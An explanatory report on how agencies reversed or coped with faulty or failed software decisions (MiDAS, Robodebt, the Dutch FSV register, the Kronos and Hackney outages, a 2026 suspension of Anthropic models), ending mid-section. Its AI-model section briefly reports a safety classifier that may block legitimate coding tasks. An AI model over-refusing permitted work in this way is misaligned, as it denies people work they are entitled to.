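An algorithm still helped determine who qualified. A nurse from Optum, a contractor, asked the questions, and software used the answers to assign each person to a tier. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that by April 2019 about 30 people had contacted Legal Aid after the department removed them from the programme. Under the new assessment, some of them were not disabled enough to qualify and others were too disabled.

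People who appealed in time had a right to keep their care until a hearing. But the plaintiffs in *Elder v. Putnam* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021) alleged that the department's computers would cut it by default within ten days of the notice unless staff in several offices stepped in. Jacqueline Dearmore ticked the box to keep her care when she appealed, a week after the department sent her notice. The department still cut her from 143 hours a month to 103 and restored the difference only three months later, after she sued. It agreed to change the default in a settlement, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023), and now assumes that people who appeal in time want their benefits to continue unless they opt out.

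## Reversing decisions already made (2015 to 2023)

The court order in Arkansas prevented new cuts to people's care but did not restore hours the algorithm had already cut. Restoring them would have meant reversing past decisions. An agency can review each decision and reverse those it finds wrong, or reverse every decision that shares a fault without reviewing any of them. Michigan reviewed about 63,000 findings of benefit fraud one by one, while Australia cancelled 470,000 welfare debts in bulk. The two are unusually easy to compare because many of the decisions in both places came from the same mistake.

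### Michigan checks its fraud findings one by one

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal ruling, describes software that followed logic trees, which led to a finding of fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

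The agency also averaged the wages an employer had reported for a three-month quarter over the whole quarter, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been earning in March. The agency demanded roughly five times what people had received in benefits, according to Undark magazine reporting cited in States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

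The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015. According to a spokesman in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), trained staff have since decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. The halt itself was easy because nobody was waiting for a fraud finding.

The old findings still stood, however. Through the autumn of 2015 the agency re-examined only cases that people had appealed, according to Congressman Sander Levin in The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*. This was a poor way to find mistakes, because appeals resolved only 4,955 cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 per cent of the total, and most of the findings that nobody appealed were also wrong. Some people may never have seen the decision against them. In a court agreement, the agency committed to sending fraud decisions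 by post as well as email, and to delaying collection while an appeal was pending, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

### What the 93 per cent error rate covers

In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. It overturned 20,965 fraud findings and upheld 1,462, an error rate of 93 per cent, according to Associated Press (2017). The review covered only cases the computer had decided alone, but Michigan Public's headline applied that rate to the state's fraud findings in general.

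In January 2017 the agency extended the review to cases in which staff had also been involved, as it announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results. The total of 43,928 overturned cases comes from SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, and the last column of the table is calculated from the others.

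| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Reviews for each finding upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% | 15.3 |
| Computer alone, full review (2017) | 40,195 | 85% | 6.7 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 1.8 |
| All findings in the full review | 62,784 | 70% | 3.3 |

States Newsroom attributes the 93 per cent figure to Michigan's Auditor General, but earlier reports, including FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), attribute it to the unemployment agency itself. If the earlier reports are right, the figure is more convincing, because the agency had good reason to prefer a lower one.

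After a reversal, a person could still have to repay benefits, but not the penalty. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

### Two years of review

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for the 6,872 reversals made by the halfway point of the second round. Averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of them. In another 15 per cent, staff reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5 per cent, the agency already had the relevant information but had received it only after making its decision. Most of the rest involved people who had never been overpaid.

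By then the U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, and reviewers reversed these cases unless the employer supplied wages for each week, which employers often didn't do. In effect, the agency reversed its largest group of errors by default, though it still opened each file and wrote to each employer.

When the review ended in August 2017, two years after the halt, the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Relatively few people were due a refund. In the first review, the agency had not collected anything in many cases, so it refunded $5.4 million to 2,571 people, roughly one person for every eight findings overturned.

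Compensation for people who had lost money without a hearing took far longer. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, but of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused, it covered only those who had paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). A court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the halt, with payments to follow that quarter, according to Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

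### Australia refunds a whole class of debts

Robodebt is the popular name for Australia's Income Compliance Program, which compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the agency calculated a debt by averaging the income in the tax records. But eligibility for benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. She would appear to have been earning while on benefits and to owe some of them back.

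The Australian government made the same mistake as Michigan, over a longer period. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for another three years, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Own motion investigation into Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (2021) records that on 19 November 2019 the agency, by then called Services Australia, announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. Like Australia's later pause of penalties against jobseekers, this halt took nothing away from recipients, but it did nothing for people who already had a debt.

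In 2020 the government decided to refund everything people had repaid on these debts, along with any interest and recovery fees. It had identified 470,000 debts, with A$721 million to refund, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to refund $721 million in robo-debts*. Debts on which people had repaid nothing would be reduced to zero. The refund went further than the halt because it included debts that the agency had only partly based on averaging, some of which presumably also rested on real evidence, such as payslips.

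To qualify for a refund, a person had to meet three tests, which Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds* sets out:

- The debt arose between 1 July 2015 and 19 November 2019.
- The agency had used averaged tax-office income to raise it.
- The person had repaid some or all of it.

The agency could check all three in its own records, so nobody had to find old payslips or argue about what they had earned in 2016. This worked only because the records showed how the agency had calculated each debt. Otherwise staff would have had to open every file to find the affected debts.

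Services Australia planned a small batch of refunds in early July 2020 to test the process, according to nestegg's *When will I get my robodebt refund?*. The New Daily's *Robodebt refunds paid* (2020) reports that officials told a parliamentary committee the agency had fully refunded 145,000 people by 30 July, at a cost of more than A$224 million. It paid most of the rest by November, a year after the halt.

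Michigan reviewed 14,454 cases in roughly the first four months of 2017, or about 3,600 a month. At that rate, reviewing Australia's 470,000 debts would have taken nearly eleven years. Australia has a much larger welfare agency and could have assigned more staff, but even at five times Michigan's rate, the review would have taken more than two years.

Finding the people owed refunds was harder than deciding how much they were owed. Ormsby (2020) explained in *Robodebt refunds are now available* that people still receiving benefits got their refunds automatically, while former recipients had to update their details online. Services Australia says a very small number of people are still owed money because it lacks their contact or bank details.

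*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the royal commission, reports a total of A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. If that total and the A$721 million cover the same debts, the government also gave up about A$1 billion that it had not yet collected.

### The Dutch tax authority still needs the register it closed

Officials in Michigan and Australia knew what the decisions were, but the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, had to work out how being listed in a register of suspicions had affected people.

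Staff used the register, FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, "fraud signalling facility"), to record "signals" such as tips from the public, requests from other agencies and oddities in tax returns. They consulted the entries when deciding whom to investigate or whether to let someone repay a debt in instalments, but no decision followed automatically from an entry. KPMG's *Rapportage verwerking van risicosignalen voor toezicht* (2020), an outside review, found no common standard for recording or judging signals. Staff rarely updated an entry after looking into it, so false and outdated suspicions stayed on file. About 5,000 employees originally had access to the register.

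The authority had switched FSV off once before, on 24 May 2019, because of concerns about exporting data. It restored the register three days later with fewer users, according to *Tijdlijn Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)*, the official timeline. In February 2020 journalists began asking about FSV. On 26 February the authority's data protection officer advised it to stop using the data, and the authority closed FSV the next day.

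New signals kept arriving at about 1,000 a month. Staff left them in the mailboxes where they arrived, which very few people could access, and about 10,000 were waiting by early 2021, according to Belastingdienst's *Toelichting specifieke onderwerpen*. The first release of a temporary tool was technically ready in January 2021, but the authority had to complete a privacy check, planned for February, before moving any signals into it. Staff could not assess the signals until further privacy work was done, and the authority hoped to finish everything by the end of March.

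For the people named in those emails, the delay was harmless or even welcome, but it left some fraud unexamined. In the benefits division, about 3 per cent of reports had eventually led to a sanction, according to Staatssecretarissen van Financiën (2020), a letter to parliament from the junior finance ministers. If the waiting signals were similar, about 300 of them would have led to a sanction.

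According to the same letter, the authority used one of its signal-handling processes to answer requests from the police, municipalities and the employee insurance agency. Stopping the process would have stopped these answers, which might have left those bodies unable to meet their own legal duties, so the authority urgently had to devise a new procedure. Anyone planning a halt should therefore ask who else depends on the system, including people who never log in to it.

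### Tracing what the register did

On the day it closed FSV, the authority also finished deleting outdated entries, which removed about 144,000 of the 330,000 people and organisations listed. Without the secured copy of the data it had kept, it could not have told most of the people it had removed that they had ever been on the list. Deleting unlawful records promptly can prevent people from finding out what happened to them, even though it seems like good privacy practice.

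Some people asked for their entries themselves. By 15 January 2021 the authority had received 280 requests and completed 204, and 52 of the other 76 were past the three-month deadline. Only experienced legal specialists could do the work, which included a phone call averaging two hours, and each completed about eight requests a month. At that rate, handling all 270,000 people who had been listed would have taken about 2,800 working years.

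Parliament demanded faster action, and from March 2021 the authority wrote to nearly everyone in FSV. In November it began sending letters that explained why it had listed each person. It also investigated the consequences for all 270,000, using the method described in Belastingdienst's *Uitleg van onderzoek naar gevolgen FSV-registratie*:

1. Divisions supplied data on events such as corrected tax returns and refused payment plans, linked by citizen number.
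2. Software applied a series of rules to each person's data to see whether such an event had occurred while the person was listed, and whether something other than FSV explained it.
3. Staff examined by hand the cases in which FSV might have had an effect.

Bulk reversal would not have worked here because the consequences varied and most people, according to the authority, had suffered none. Sorting the cases automatically and then reviewing the doubtful ones was a sensible compromise.

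The rules could still miss some harm. If the authority had refused someone a payment plan, for example, the rules checked whether FSV contained a "1x1" mark, a code for possible fraud. If there was no mark, the authority concluded that the refusal had another cause. But an employee could have refused the plan because of a damaging comment in the entry. KPMG had found that FSV kept only limited logs, so nobody could establish afterwards who had looked at what. People whom the rules classed as unharmed ought to be able to ask for a manual check.

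### Reinstating Medicaid coverage before checking it

The American Medicaid fault of 2023, in which states' software checked households instead of individuals, was much better suited to bulk reversal. CMS had states restore coverage to the people affected while terminations for missing paperwork were on hold. Its figure of nearly 500,000 people was an early estimate, not a count of completed reinstatements.

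People had lost coverage only because a form had not come back. No official had found them ineligible, so there was no finding to review. Some of those who regained coverage may not have qualified, but a state could check again at the next renewal, so it would cover anyone reinstated by mistake for a limited time.

### When bulk reversal is justified

An agency first needs a shared error that it can identify from its records. It then has to compare the cost of reversing some sound decisions with the cost of reviewing everything. Bulk reversal is cheaper overall if:

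(1 − p) × L < c + p × D

Here p is the share of decisions that are wrong, L is the loss from reversing a sound one, c is the cost of reviewing a case, and D is the harm that waiting for review does to a wrongly treated person. A high error rate, expensive reviews, serious harm from waiting and a small loss from reversing sound decisions each favour bulk reversal.

The table shows how large the loss from reversing each sound decision could have been in Michigan with bulk reversal still the better choice. It assumes that a review costs $100, and gives results first if waiting did no harm and then if waiting cost each wrongly accused person $500.

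| Fraud findings | Share wrong | Largest loss, no harm from waiting | Largest loss, $500 harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 93% | $1,500 | $8,700 |
| Computer alone, full review | 85% | $670 | $3,500 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 44% | $180 | $570 |

Michigan refunded an average of about $470 for each finding it reversed. Clearing a real fraudster would lose the state more, because that person might still have owed thousands in penalties. The case for reversing the computer-only findings in bulk still looks strong, especially since living with a fraud finding for two years could easily have cost someone more than $500. Individual review made more sense for findings that involved an investigator, except those based on averaged wages, which the agency could have reversed together.

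An agency can quickly estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample of cases. A sample of 400 from Michigan's first group would have given an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of the true rate, 19 times out of 20. At the agency's later pace, reviewing those cases would have taken less than a week.

An agency can also reverse part of a decision. Most people whose fraud findings Michigan overturned had unintentionally received overpayments, so cancelling their debts in bulk would have written off money they did owe. Michigan could have cancelled the fraud findings and penalties in bulk and left the ordinary overpayments for staff to check later. People would have stopped paying penalties within months, and the state would have kept its claim to the overpaid benefits.

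Reversing decisions in bulk is a poor way to compensate people for the harm those decisions caused. Two people owed the same refund may have suffered very differently if one of them also lost a home. An agency can assess any further compensation individually, but it should not delay the refund to do so.

### The objection about public money

Reversing decisions in bulk gives money to some people who were not entitled to it. Taxpayers bear the cost, and people who reported their income correctly may reasonably feel cheated. Stuart Robert, the Australian minister responsible for the refunds, seems to have anticipated these objections. iTnews' *Govt to pay back $721m wrongly raised through robodebt* reports that he stressed the government would continue to recover all its other income compliance debts, to protect the integrity of the welfare system.

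Considering only cost, the objection has some merit. If reviewing each Robodebt case had cost A$300, the whole review would have cost A$141 million, or about 8 per cent of the A$1.73 billion in debts. It would have paid for itself if the government could have collected more than that share in debts people really owed. Many people probably did owe something, because averaging can exaggerate a real debt as well as create a false one.

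But this calculation assumes that reviewers could have established what people owed, which would have required fortnightly wage records going back to 2015 or earlier. Michigan often could not get employers to supply weekly figures for cases only two to four years old. An expensive review saves no money if it can't establish the debt, unless the agency repeats its original mistake of treating missing records as proof of the debt.

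The better reply is that a government that takes money from someone should be able to show that the person owes it, and an averaged income doesn't show that. Australia was returning money it had no sound basis for taking, even if some of the people had been overpaid. The same is true of Michigan, where the fund that receives penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. SBAM, a small-business association, connects that rise to MiDAS. Part of the $20.8 million in refunds came from that fund.

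This reply is weaker where reversal could harm someone else, or where the sum is large and the agency has good evidence to check. If software had barred a group of people from working with children, for example, an agency should review each case individually, starting with the people who have lost their jobs, rather than readmit everyone because of a 93 per cent error rate.

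## When a supplier's system stops (2020 to 2026)

Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands chose when to stop their software, but an employer or agency that relies on a supplier can lose a system overnight without deciding to halt it. Such an outage is an unplanned test of whether staff can keep paying people and handling cases manually. It does not show whether the system's decisions were sound. For example, a payroll program that underpaid nurses before an outage will underpay them again once engineers restore it.

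Outages are easier to handle than deliberate halts because the rules and the staff's authority usually stay the same, and the last decision about each person is as valid as it was before the outage. But they can also be harder, because staff may lose their records along with the software.

### Kronos customers lose their time records

On 11 December 2021 Ultimate Kronos Group (UKG), an American company, noticed unusual activity in Kronos Private Cloud, where it hosted software for thousands of employers. The cause was ransomware, which makes data unreadable until the victim pays. UKG warned that repairs could take several weeks and told customers to make other arrangements in the meantime, according to the American Hospital Association's *H-ISAC TLP White* (2021). Employers lost attendance records, shift scheduling and payroll functions, as SHRM's *UKG Hack Disrupts Scheduling and Payroll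 for Thousands of Employers* describes.

Sullivan (2022) reports in *Hackers disrupt payroll for thousands of employers* that the outage affected about 8 million employees. Five weeks after the attack, UKG still expected to need until the end of January to restore service, which would make the outage about seven weeks long. Foley & Lardner reminded employers in *Timeout! Guidance for Employers amid Kronos Outage* that their duties under employment law still applied during the outage.

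Employers recorded hours by whatever means they had. Most of Santa Fe's 1,500 or so city employees filled in a spreadsheet every two weeks, while other organisations collected hours through online forms or by email. Lawyers quoted by BenefitsPRO (2021) recommended paper timecards and told employers to reconstruct the hours already lost from the current pay period. Reconstructing hours is much harder than keeping timecards, because people have to remember shifts they thought a computer had recorded.

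Hospitals had particular trouble because they run complicated shifts around the clock and the outage coincided with a wave of covid. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association told Sullivan that a clinical manager who processes timesheets by hand is not managing patient care.

### Repeating the last pay run

Some employers paid people for their scheduled hours or sent everyone the same amount as in an earlier pay period instead of calculating pay. Repeating a pay run is quick because the bank details and amounts already exist, and it gets money to most people on payday. But it pays the right amount only to people whose work and pay have not changed since.

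Suppose five employees earn $30 an hour for an 80-hour fortnight, and $45 an hour for overtime. Their employer repeats the previous fortnight's payments:

| Employee | Repeated payment | Pay due | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works the same hours as before | $2,400 | $2,400 | None |
| Works 12 hours of overtime, none last time | $2,400 | $2,940 | $540 owed to employee |
| Works no overtime, 12 hours last time | $2,940 | $2,400 | $540 owed to employer |
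| Started after the last pay run | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 owed to employee |
| Left after the last pay run | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 owed to employer |

The employer pays the correct total, $10,140, but four of the five people receive the wrong amount. A finance director who checks only the total would not notice the errors. If the second employee works the same overtime for three fortnights while the employer keeps repeating the old payment, the errors add up and she is underpaid by $1,620.

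The timing in 2021 made underpayment more likely because people worked extra shifts over Christmas. A hospital in Missoula, Montana, copied an early December payslip, and more than 250 nurses were underpaid, according to their union. Employees of a hospital system in Jacksonville, Florida, said they had gone six weeks without overtime or holiday pay. Larry Kroeck, who worked in a hospital cafeteria in Pittsburgh, sued over 54 missing hours. He said his supervisors told him that 2,000 others had the same problem and nothing could be done. Sullivan reports no complaints about overpayment, but overpaid employees have less reason to contact a reporter.

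Federal law requires employers to make up the shortfalls when they can. To do so, payroll staff have to:

1. Collect each person's actual hours from the forms, timecards and shift rotas.
2. Enter them under the dates worked, so that the right overtime and holiday rates apply.
3. Recalculate every affected pay period and subtract what the employer has already paid.
4. Pay any shortfall, arrange repayment of any excess, and correct the tax records.

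Sullivan reported that finance and HR departments faced weeks of this work after the software returned, and that the work could delay employees' annual tax forms in the worst cases. Cleveland set up a "war room" to reconcile pay for its 8,000 employees.

If the schedule is still available, paying scheduled hours is usually better than repeating an earlier pay run, because it includes new starters and planned holiday shifts and excludes people who have left. Employers can add an advance for overtime that a supervisor confirms. They should be careful about overpaying, because recovering the money can take years, as with Canada's Phoenix system. An employer that halted a system for calculating pay wrongly should not repeat that system's payments, since they may contain the same mistakes.

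### Hackney pays old claims but cannot decide new ones

On 11 October 2020 attackers encrypted 440,000 files at Hackney council in London and deleted a tenth of its backup, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The ICO also describes a dormant account whose username and password were the same (ICO, 2024). Hackney hosted the affected systems itself (Hackney Citizen, *Town Hall ‘still working to recover data’*), so this was not strictly a supplier's failure. But its staff were in much the same position as UKG's customers, because they lost the software and the data at once.

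The council told Inside Housing that it could pay housing benefit, which helps tenants with their rent, within a week of the attack (*Hackney to procure new IT system after three years of struggle*). Fewer than 0.5 per cent of claimants were paid late, by three working days, according to Hackney Gazette's *Hackney Council’s services likely to face disruption ‘for some time’*. But nobody could make a new application for housing benefit, for a reduction in council tax (a local property tax), or for a place on the housing waiting list.

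Hackney council lost all its benefit systems for more than six months and afterwards still could not process many types of claim, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (20 010 923)* (2021), a ruling on a resident's complaint. So the council could pay existing claimants but could not work out what anyone was entitled to.

There is no public explanation of how the council worked out the payments, but the errors resemble those that repeating an earlier pay run would cause. Five months after the attack, wrong payments were going to people whose circumstances or bank details had recently changed, according to council officers in Hackney Citizen's *Cyber attack* (2021). People moving to Universal Credit, the national benefit replacing housing benefit for most people of working age, risked being overpaid. The problems affected hundreds of people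 at any one time, out of about 35,000 recipients; 500 people would be 1.4 per cent.

That is a good result for an emergency measure, but the same people could be underpaid for months. Miss B, whose complaint led to the ruling, had sent the council proof of her son's disability benefit two days before the attack. In February 2021 the council told her to keep paying her usual council tax, which was already too high. A year after the attack, it still owed her about £1,100. The ombudsman had the council pay her another £250 and give her a date for the rest.

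Another claimant, Mr B, had sent his last documents in September 2020. The council got its systems back at the end of May 2021, after an outage of less than eight months, and then had to work through the backlog. It reassessed his housing benefit in September 2021 and his council tax reduction only in February 2022, after a sixteen-month delay, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (21 006 884)* (2022).

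A refusal can be urgent too, because the claimant may need to apply for a different benefit. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (23 000 844)*, a man waited until September 2021 to learn that he did not qualify for housing benefit and should have claimed Universal Credit. Universal Credit covered only one month before his new claim, so he received nothing for most of the time since February and borrowed from family and friends to pay his rent. If a few questions over the phone would have revealed the problem, Hackney could have directed him to Universal Credit in February without any software.

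Kensington and Chelsea, another London council, took longer to restart payments after its own cyber attack. In the first week of February 2026 it expected to pay about £10 million through a temporary system, covering housing benefit owed since 24 November, according to Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Housing Benefit update after the cyber attack* (2026). Tenants had waited about ten weeks. Hackney's approach of paying promptly and correcting the resulting errors later was better for most people.

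### Experienced social workers without case notes

Hackney also lost Mosaic, its database of adults receiving social care, and social workers had to work without the information it held. Software had not been making their decisions, so their skills had not eroded and their authority was unchanged.

Hackney Council lost an estimated five years of data in the attack, according to Hackney Citizen's *Council admits it can’t guarantee safety of ‘burnt-out’ social workers* (2021). Staff used an interim database with little history and could not see case notes until April 2021. They also lost the warnings that identified residents who might be dangerous to visit. The council's risk register recorded "insufficient information to safely run the service". Helen Woodland, who ran social care, said staff still had to make professional judgements without knowing the background of a case. Several permanent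 social workers named the attack as a key reason for leaving, and the council struggled to replace them.

Mosaic went live again in 2022. The Care Quality Commission's regulatory assessment *Hackney Council* (2026) found that the council was still developing the system to full capacity more than five years after the attack.

Manual records did not always make up for the lost systems. A director told the Hackney Gazette that housing staff went back to "pen and paper", and Inside Housing's sources said some housing systems ran on makeshift tools similar to spreadsheets for almost three years. According to Hackney Citizen's *Cyber attack has delayed payments to people self-isolating, report reveals*, staff kept a manual list of households entering and leaving temporary accommodation, but could not reconcile the figures because the rent accounts were on a system they couldn't open. A list kept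 during an outage needs the same reference numbers as the system it will later be merged into, or someone will have to match every entry by hand.

Recovering from the cyber attack cost Hackney Council £12.2 million in the 2021–22 financial year alone, according to Hackney Citizen's *Cyber attack recovery effort cost Hackney Council over £12m last year* (2022). A separate read-only copy of the most important records would have cost far less. The Local Government Association's *Managing a cyber incident impacting adult social care services* warns that staff could lose care plans, risk assessments and safeguarding records, so it would be sensible to copy these first.

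### Swedish employers lose sick-leave files

A cyberattack on Miljödata over the weekend of 23–24 August 2025 disrupted services in more than 200 Swedish municipalities, according to Paganini (2025), in *200 Swedish municipalities impacted by a major cyberattack on IT provider*. Miljödata supplied HR software to 80 per cent of the country's municipalities, where managers and HR staff used it for medical certificates, rehabilitation and injuries at work. The Halland region lost separate systems for sick leave, injury reports and HR management, as ITPro's *Ransomware attack on IT supplier disrupts hundreds of Swedish municipalities* reported.

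Miljödata isolated its systems to contain the attack. Karlstad University's *Update about cyberattack on system provider* records that the university heard about the attack on Monday 25 August. The agricultural university SLU restarted Adato, the rehabilitation system, on 1 September, nine days after the attack (SLU, *Cyber Incident at Miljödata Leads to Personal Data Leak*, 2025). Other customers may have waited longer.

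There seems to be no public account of what managers used instead, what mistakes followed, or how they later updated the files. A short outage may have caused few problems, because a manager can phone an employee on sick leave and write up the conversation afterwards. But managers still have to keep injury reports and medical certificates somewhere, and a certificate in one manager's inbox is easy to lose. The case is therefore weak evidence that Swedish employers had a good manual fallback.

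The leak did more harm than the interruption. Attackers published sensitive data on about 1.5 million people, including employees of the airline SAS, which had stopped using Adato in June 2021. Miljödata should have deleted SAS's data, but two old reports remained (SAS, *Cyberattack on Miljödata*, 2025).

### A government order withdraws an AI model

Customers can also lose access to a working AI model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspession* (Davison, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from others at scale, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to TechTarget's *Anthropic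 models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days later, and customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

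There is no public evidence that the suspension stopped any HR or case-handling work. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have built it into anything important, and Anthropic's other models kept working. NDTV nevertheless describes a shock to thousands of businesses. In the HR trade press, *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) presents the suspension as a warning against depending on one supplier. Dunham's source is an executive at Cohere, a competitor of Anthropic.

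The lack of reports is only weak reassurance, because an employer may not know which model it uses. Sharma points out in *Before enabling embedded AI, Indian enterprises need vendor model disclosure* that an HR product may use another company's model to screen, summarise or rank information. If that model disappears, the employer sees only that a feature has stopped working or, if the supplier switches to another model, that its results have changed.

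When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that blocks sensitive requests before they reach the model, and warned that it might also block some legitimate coding tasks. BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, reported that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and said that requests too often went to an older model. Nobody had independently verified those results, according to International Business Times UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Coding scores are also weak evidence of how a model will handle benefit claims. Still, a customer can't assume that a model returning under the same name will make the same decisions.

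### Replacing a model with another model, fixed rules or people

An organisation that loses a model can switch to another one, use software with fixed rules, or have people do the work. The example agency from earlier receives 1,000 cases a day, can decide 300 by hand, and can decide 1,200 a day after the restart. Suppose it loses its model for 20 working days, and that fixed rules could settle 60 per cent of cases:

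| Fallback | Backlog after 20 working days | Working days to clear |
|---|---|---|
| Another model, tested beforehand | 0 | 0 |
| Staff for 10 days while testing another model, then that model | 7,000 | 35 |
| Fixed rules for 60 per cent of cases, staff for the rest | 2,000 | 10 |
| Staff only | 14,000 | 70 |

A substitute model keeps the most capacity, but the agency has to validate it separately because two models with the same accuracy can be wrong about different people. If each makes the wrong yes-or-no decision in 5 per cent of cases, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 9.5 per cent of them. At the example agency, the switch would change the answer for 95 people a day.

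The agency can test a substitute on closed cases whose correct answers it knows. If the model makes no mistakes in a random sample of 300, the agency can be about 95 per cent confident that the model's error rate is below 1 per cent. But if one claimant in 100 is self-employed, the sample will contain only about three such people, so the agency should test extra cases of each unusual type. It also needs to test the model together with its instructions and the program that reads its answers. If staff first have to establish the correct answers, 300 cases will take a full day of the agency's manual capacity, which is much easier to spare before an outage than during one.

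Forrester, a research firm, recommends testing a fallback model in advance and listing every process that has a specific model hard-coded, according to 石川 (2026) in *「生成AIは大手なら安心」とは限らない?*, an article for Japanese IT managers. It also points out that switching to a supplier in another country only exposes the customer to a different government. During the Fable 5 suspension, another Claude model would have been the simplest substitute. That would not help if all of the supplier's models became unavailable, so an agency with urgent cases also needs a second supplier.

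Fixed rules are easier to check, because staff can read them and trace each decision. They work well when eligibility depends on age, income or dates, but badly when someone has to interpret a doctor's letter. The table probably understates the backlog under fixed rules, since the cases left for staff would be the difficult ones. If those took twice as long, staff could decide only 150 a day, and the backlog would reach 5,000 instead of 2,000.

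People are the slowest option but can handle cases that nobody anticipated, provided they still have the skill and can open the records. They are also safer when an agency has stopped a model because its decisions were unfair or unlawful, since a second model could reproduce the fault, particularly if it receives the same instructions and data. In that situation I would not count a substitute model as a fallback until it had passed a test for that fault.

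### Contract terms for notice, data and earlier versions

After the Kronos outage, Santa Fe's information security chief, Bradley Purdy, predicted that customers would want their contracts to say in much more detail what happens when a system fails. New York's transport authority had already taken the first steps towards legal action against UKG. Compensation may help a customer's finances, but it comes too late to help anyone decide a case during an outage.

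**Notice** gives a customer time to test a replacement. It is most useful when a supplier plans to retire or change a model, because the customer can run the old and new models in parallel. The contract should set a minimum notice period longer than the customer's testing takes, and should also require notice of changes to safety filters, usage limits and any model underneath the product. Anthropic's subscribers had reason to want such notice in July 2026, when the company planned to restrict Fable 5 to pay-per-use customers a week after its return. Anthropic extended their access by a few days after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

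No contract could have given customers much notice of the June suspension, because Anthropic itself had only 90 minutes. Forrester adds that the law may forbid a supplier from warning its customers. A contractual right to notice therefore can't replace a tested fallback.

**Data export** helps in an outage only if it has already happened, because a right to request the data can't be used while the supplier's systems are down. The contract should provide for automatic copies, daily for payroll, in a format that staff can open without the supplier's software. Payroll copies should include hours, rates, schedules and bank details. Case handling copies should include the documents people submitted, the decisions and the reasons for them. The customer should store the copies apart from the supplier's network and test that staff can use them.

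The same clause should require the supplier to delete the data, including old reports and backups, when the contract ends and to provide evidence of the deletion. SAS's experience suggests that a promise to delete is not enough.

**Access to earlier versions** lets a customer undo an update that makes decisions worse. A customer can keep the old program if the software is installed on its own computers. A hosted AI model runs only as long as the supplier offers it, so the contract should specify a fixed version and how long it will remain available after its successor is released. This would protect against a bad update, but not against an attack or a government order that takes every version offline. An organisation can reduce its dependence on the supplier by running a model on its own computers, which Forrester suggests considering, but it must then maintain and secure the model itself.

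Many employers will never deal with the company that makes the model, so they need the HR supplier to tell them which model it uses and pass on any notice it receives. Forrester also advises asking whether the supplier has tested its plan for losing that model. Employers could ask for the results of the last test, including how many cases the supplier processed and how many decisions changed.

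## Australia pauses and restarts jobseeker penalties (2022 to 2026)

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) could choose when to stop the software that cancelled jobseekers' benefits, unlike an employer whose software stops because its supplier fails. In September 2023 lawyers warned DEWR that some of the cancellations might be unlawful, but it took almost ten months to pause them. The risk of a backlog was no reason to delay, because jobseekers would not have been waiting for their benefits to be cancelled.

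### How demerits lead to penalties

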